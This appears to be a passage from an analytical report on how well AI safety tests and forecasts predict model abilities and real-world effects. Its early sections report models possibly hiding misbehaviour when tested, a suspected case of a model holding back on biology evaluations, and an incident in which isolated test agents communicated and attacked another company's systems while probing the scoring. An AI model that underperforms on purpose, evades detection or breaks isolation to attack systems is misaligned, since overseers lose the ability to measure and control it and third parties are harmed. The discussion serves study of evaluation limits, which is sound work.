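Good behaviour in a test is ambiguous for the same reason. After the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents attacked another company during a test, OpenAI simulated similar conditions and gave models a chance to attack nearby systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to improved training, which may be right. But METR had already said that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

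Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities in biology gave different results. OpenAI found little progress over GPT-6 Astra in its own tests, the outside testers Sequitur Research found large improvements, and another group, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model held back, but tests often disagree for ordinary reasons, so these results do not establish that it did.

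Models' ability to recognise when they are being tested gives stronger support than the shortage of hard tasks does to the claim that more powerful technologies are harder to assess. The shortage comes mainly from how quickly models improve. If AI progress stopped for two years, testers could build longer tasks and measure today's models accurately. A pause would not remove models' ability to recognise tests, because that ability comes from greater capability.

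### How well tests predict real use

A model can do well on a test without helping people much in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole set, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The models dated from mid-2025, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began applying stronger biological safeguards as a precaution.

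Only four people with AI and five without it finished, so the trial does not show that the models were harmless. Statistically, such small numbers are compatible with AI having done anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. A trial would need about 640 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had released more capable models, to which the findings may not apply.

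AI research shows a similar gap between test results and practice. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A few months earlier, METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was more than 11 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

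METR points out that its tasks differ from ordinary work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares the model with a person who is new to the problem. An OpenAI researcher already knows the company's software, so a job that takes that researcher three hours might take a newcomer several days. Part of the gap may therefore come from how human time is measured.

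A success rate of 46% could also matter more to an attacker than to an employer. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 95%. That helps someone who can recognise success and easily try again, as is often possible with software. In a biology laboratory, a failed attempt may take weeks and leave no clue about what went wrong.

### When a test causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

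The agents were not in public use, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as evidence of growing risks from increasingly capable AI systems. The company paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack.

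That finding is only partly reassuring, because testers often have to remove safeguards to see what a model can do. A test can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, as it was at Hugging Face. Stricter isolation reduces the danger but can make the test less realistic, and perhaps easier for the model to recognise as a test. Testers don't have to make this compromise with weak models, which can't break out of even a loosely secured simulated network.

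### Whether better tests would be enough

One could argue that these limits apply to the tests of 2026 and aren't permanent. METR has added longer tasks, and OpenAI has replaced a benchmark it no longer trusted. The Critical finding also shows that testers can establish that a very capable model is dangerous, at least when they can safely demonstrate the danger.

Safety tests provide the strongest evidence in cybersecurity, where testers can attack a copy of a real system and see whether the attack works. Testers cannot ethically let people build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps them, so they have to use harmless substitutes, whose results may not carry over to real weapons.

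Better tests are also slow and expensive to build. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Other sets of tasks are also becoming too easy for more capable models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well the model does without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all the tasks, so the estimate of its time horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

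Outsiders may not be able to check the results even when the tests are good. In November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol also needed OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the review as formal oversight. Developers could reduce these problems of access and independence without better tests.

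### One model with two levels of safeguards

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability without showing whether releasing it would make people less safe. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, said that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The public would get a version that refuses many requests about cyberattacks. The more advanced abilities would go first to a small group of testers, then to a wider group working on defence.

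Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are Anthropic's two configurations of a single model, as are their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available to selected users. Since the underlying model is the same, the difference in risk comes from who can use which abilities. In the simple model of benefit and harm, restricting access lowers *q*, the share of use that is bad, without changing the AI's power.

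The developer then has to show that the safeguards work, which requires more testing. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success with each request, ten requests would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The real chance may be much lower, because OpenAI also monitors conversations and applies stricter rules to suspicious accounts. Later models do not automatically resist manipulation better. OpenAI found that Astra was initially easier to manipulate in some respects, and had to adjust which requests the model refused. Applying different rules to different users also requires keeping the model itself secure, because a thief who copied it could try to remove the safeguards.

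## How well AI's abilities and effects have been forecast

Safety tests measure existing models, but developers and governments also want to predict the abilities and effects of later ones. This involves different forecasting problems: how well future models will perform on average across many tasks, whether they will acquire a particular ability, and how they will change the world outside the laboratory.

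### Average performance

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 50%, the loss for that word is 0.69 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5), and at 25% it is 1.39.

Average loss falls predictably as developers train models with more compute, meaning more calculation. The relationship, known as a scaling law, is roughly

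*L* = *aC*^(−*α*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *α* are constants. If *α* is 0.05, which is close to the value that OpenAI researchers reported in 2020, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. According to Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, such laws hold over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations, provided that developers increase compute, data and model size together. Developers can therefore work out beforehand what a given loss will cost, which makes it less risky to invest in very large models.

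Employers and regulators can't tell from an 11% fall in loss what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the scores together. Two models that both get nearly everything right on an easy benchmark can still be ranked by their results on harder ones.

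Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This trend has been good enough for short-term forecasts. A trend line fitted to record-setting models released up to June 2026 gave a forecast of about 165 for the next record if it came on 3 September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch gave it 167. The record rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra.

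The same kind of forecast made two years earlier would have been much too low. Before reasoning models, the best score was rising by only about 6 points a year. At that rate, the record in June 2026 would have been about 144, but it was 162. That error of about 18 points is as large as the improvement from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Gemini 2.5 Pro two years later.

Even in hindsight, it is unclear when the pace changed. Another Epoch AI analysis estimates that it rose from 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that extending trends has worked reasonably well but cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

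### How small differences in growth compound

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. Lee recounts that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. The time horizon rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in late 2024, and about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. Over two years, doubling every four months multiplies it by 64, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 11. A 12-hour horizon would grow to tasks of about 19 working weeks at the faster rate and about three at the slower one.

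Forecasters could reasonably have chosen either rate, because the estimate depends on how far back the data go. METR's update of January 2026 gave these figures:

| Models included | Doubling time | Implied growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 13 times |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 48 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 295 times |

The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated the doubling time at about four months. A forecaster who uses only recent models will notice a change in pace sooner, but has fewer data points and may mistake noise for acceleration. The starting point is also uncertain. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom, while 64-fold growth is only about six times 11-fold growth.

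Poor records make AI harder to forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones and turned into an audit of the data. Few records gave both a system's resources and its abilities. Benchmarks sometimes changed scale between versions, and many seemingly separate observations came from the same few sources. Such record-keeping problems could make any technology look less predictable than it is.

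### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A forecaster who knows a model's average performance may still be wrong about a particular ability. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than the average for the season. If forecasts for 100 tasks are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average will typically be wrong by only 1 point.

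Ganguli and colleagues give examples of abilities that improved sharply as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored little better than guessing on a broad test of knowledge until they were very large. The full model scored 60%.

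In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and other institutions gave the name "emergent abilities" to abilities that appear only in larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models perform at random on a task until they reach a certain scale, after which performance rises well above random. Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025). If dangerous abilities also emerged this way, tests on small models would give no warning of them.

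The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right, and its chance of getting each digit right is *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of a fully correct answer is then *p*^10, which rises only from 0.1% to about 3% as *p* goes from 50% to 70%, but reaches 35% when *p* is 90% and 82% when *p* is 98%. Scoring only whole answers would therefore make steady improvement on each digit look like a sudden jump.

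Small tests can also hide early progress. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 74% chance of getting none right on a 300-question test. It would then score the same as a model with no ability.

Other researchers have found jumps that a change of scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability they gave to each answer. Performance still began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also rejects the idea that emergent abilities disappear under better scoring, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols.

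For a forecaster, whether a jump could have been predicted matters more than whether it is "real". Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is encouraging here, because someone who tracked the score for each digit could have predicted the jump in whole answers. The jump is no less important for being predictable, since an attacker who must complete ten steps gains little from a model that usually fails at one of them, but a great deal from a slightly better model that usually completes all ten.

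Sudden changes also don't seem to be limited to powerful models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models that appeared in several continuous measures at once. This is some evidence against the idea that abilities become more erratic as models become more powerful.

### Predicting performance on a given task

Researchers have recently moved from arguing about jumps in performance to measuring how often task performance is predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on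 which performance falls before it rises. It concludes that careful scoring reduces these irregularities but does not eliminate them.

Forecasting methods are also improving. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) bases its forecasts on both training compute, the usual measure, and the amount of text a model receives with a question. It reports accurate predictions for two versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a separate neural network to forecast a model's later scores from its earlier ones. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

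That error is small, but it is an average, and one badly missed ability could matter more than 65 accurate forecasts. The method also needs earlier scores to extend, so it can't reveal an ability nobody has thought to test. Developers also rarely scale a model up without changing anything else. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that loss is a reliable guide to ability as long as the training data stay fixed, but companies often change both the data and the training methods between models.

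Some of a model's abilities remain unknown even after training. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right prompts could get it to discuss anything. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They strongly oppose this use, but tested it to show that a model may have a harmful ability in a field where its developer would have no reason to look.

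Ganguli and colleagues write that these properties become more pronounced with scale, so that larger models "tend to be harder to characterize than smaller ones". This is close to the claim that more powerful technologies are harder to predict. Their reason is that a more capable model can respond usefully in more fields, so there is more to check. Their examples illustrate the problem well, but they did not compare how accurately people had predicted the abilities of small and large models. If they are right, the difficulty comes from the range of a model's uses, as it did with the laser.

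### Forecasts that people have scored

For a direct test of foresight, we can look at predictions that people wrote down beforehand. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

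| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
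| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, even though both scores changed greatly. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Epoch suggests that some forecasters did not extend the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publicising high cybersecurity scores. A better theory of AI would not have corrected the second mistake, because it was about how companies behave.

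Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's scores about as well as those who expected such machines later. Accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the next decade.

A more detailed scenario overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assesses its own scenario and estimates that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a change expected to take 12 months would take about 18. The group judges that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

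The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged and which forecast of time horizons is used. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, so the project averaged across categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the project's original graph, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 104% of the pace that the project's model actually implied.

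Both *AI 2027* and the survey overestimated models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps partly because some of its tests were faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, mostly ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%.

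Other experts underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

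The 33% is less impressive than it seems. The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 got this score on the set from the third quarter of 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them. With five successes out of 15, a model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%. The experts were wrong about the score that would decide the question, but that score is much weaker evidence of how far they misjudged the model's ability.

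Forecasters of AI have erred in both directions, and the direction depends partly on who is forecasting. The annual State of AI Report makes broader predictions about the coming year and later grades them itself. It counts 33 of the 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

### Effects on work and output

In the AI Digest survey, the worst forecasts were about revenue and public opinion. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected it to double or triple, but it rose almost fivefold. Respondents underestimated revenue even though they were unusually inclined to expect rapid progress. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

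A large change in AI's abilities may have a much smaller effect on what people release and use. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in 2026 that AI tools had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. A forecast that releases would grow as much as coding activity would have overestimated their growth by up to a factor of six. Programmers still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it.

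Firms have also taken up AI more slowly than benchmark scores have improved. The share of American firms that reported using AI rose from about 18% to 22% over eight months in answers to the same US Census Bureau question. This is compatible with soaring revenue, since existing customers can use AI far more without changing the share of firms that use it.

Evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. In an August 2026 update to their research on young workers, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but they did find that employment among 22–25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in 2025 that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in Danish occupations exposed to them. These findings could both be right, because the Danish study covered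 workers of all ages in an earlier period, and an employer can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's hours.

Forecasts about jobs can be hard to evaluate even after the outcome is known, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows. People with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new hires at the largest technology companies in 2023 and about 7% by late 2025. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% through 2040. Some panellists attribute the low share to AI and others to the wider economy. If it stays low, both groups will have predicted the number correctly, but at least one will have been wrong about the cause.

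### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects lag behind its abilities because new methods must first be turned into useful products and then adopted, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the term does not mean minor.

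The findings on software releases and adoption fit this view well, as do the companies' own records of AI use, at least as Naam reads them. He argues that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents can complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied, so the gap between the two is widening. Revenue growth fits less well, because customers increased their spending faster than even enthusiasts had expected.

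If AI is adopted slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have more time to observe its effects and respond. But slow adoption doesn't make the effects foreseeable, and it limits some harms more than others. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not depend on any customer adopting the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would work under several possible futures because they do not claim to know which will occur.

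The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is less committed to any one path and treats a slowdown, continued progress at the current rate and a sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030. That range includes both the normal-technology view and something like *AI 2027*. It fairly describes expert disagreement, but a government still has to decide which of these futures to prepare for first.

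### Whether AI's effects have become harder to predict

People misjudged the effects of much weaker AI too. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they did. Developers built software that reads many scans well, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who do much more than read scans. The systems Hinton had in mind could do one narrow task, so the generality of today's models can't explain his mistake.

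The AI Digest survey also supports this conclusion. The same people forecast the same technology for the same year, and their forecasts of its abilities were mostly better than their forecasts of its effects. The technology's power was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. A benchmark has fixed questions and a published trend, while revenue and public concern depend on what millions of people decide.

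Testing whether AI's effects have become harder to predict would require forecasts of similar effects, over similar periods, for several generations of models. The State of AI Report comes closest to providing these, but its topics change from year to year and its overall hit rate does not show a trend. The available evidence therefore supports the claim that AI's effects are hard to predict, but does not settle whether they have become harder to predict.

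AI can speed up its own development, which could make it harder to predict than less powerful technologies. METR estimates that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

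If the earlier pace was 15 index points a year, METR's range implies a gain of about 20 to 45 points over the next year. The low and high ends of that range are about as far apart as GPT-4 and GPT-5, which differ by 24 points. A weaker AI that contributed nothing to research would not add this uncertainty, because the pace would depend only on researchers' efforts.

Anyone looking only at released models could still doubt that the pace has changed, since GPT-6 Astra fell well within the range the old trend predicted. Mowshowitz says the acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. Outside forecasters can't include those models, so they may be extending a trend that people inside the companies already know is out of date.
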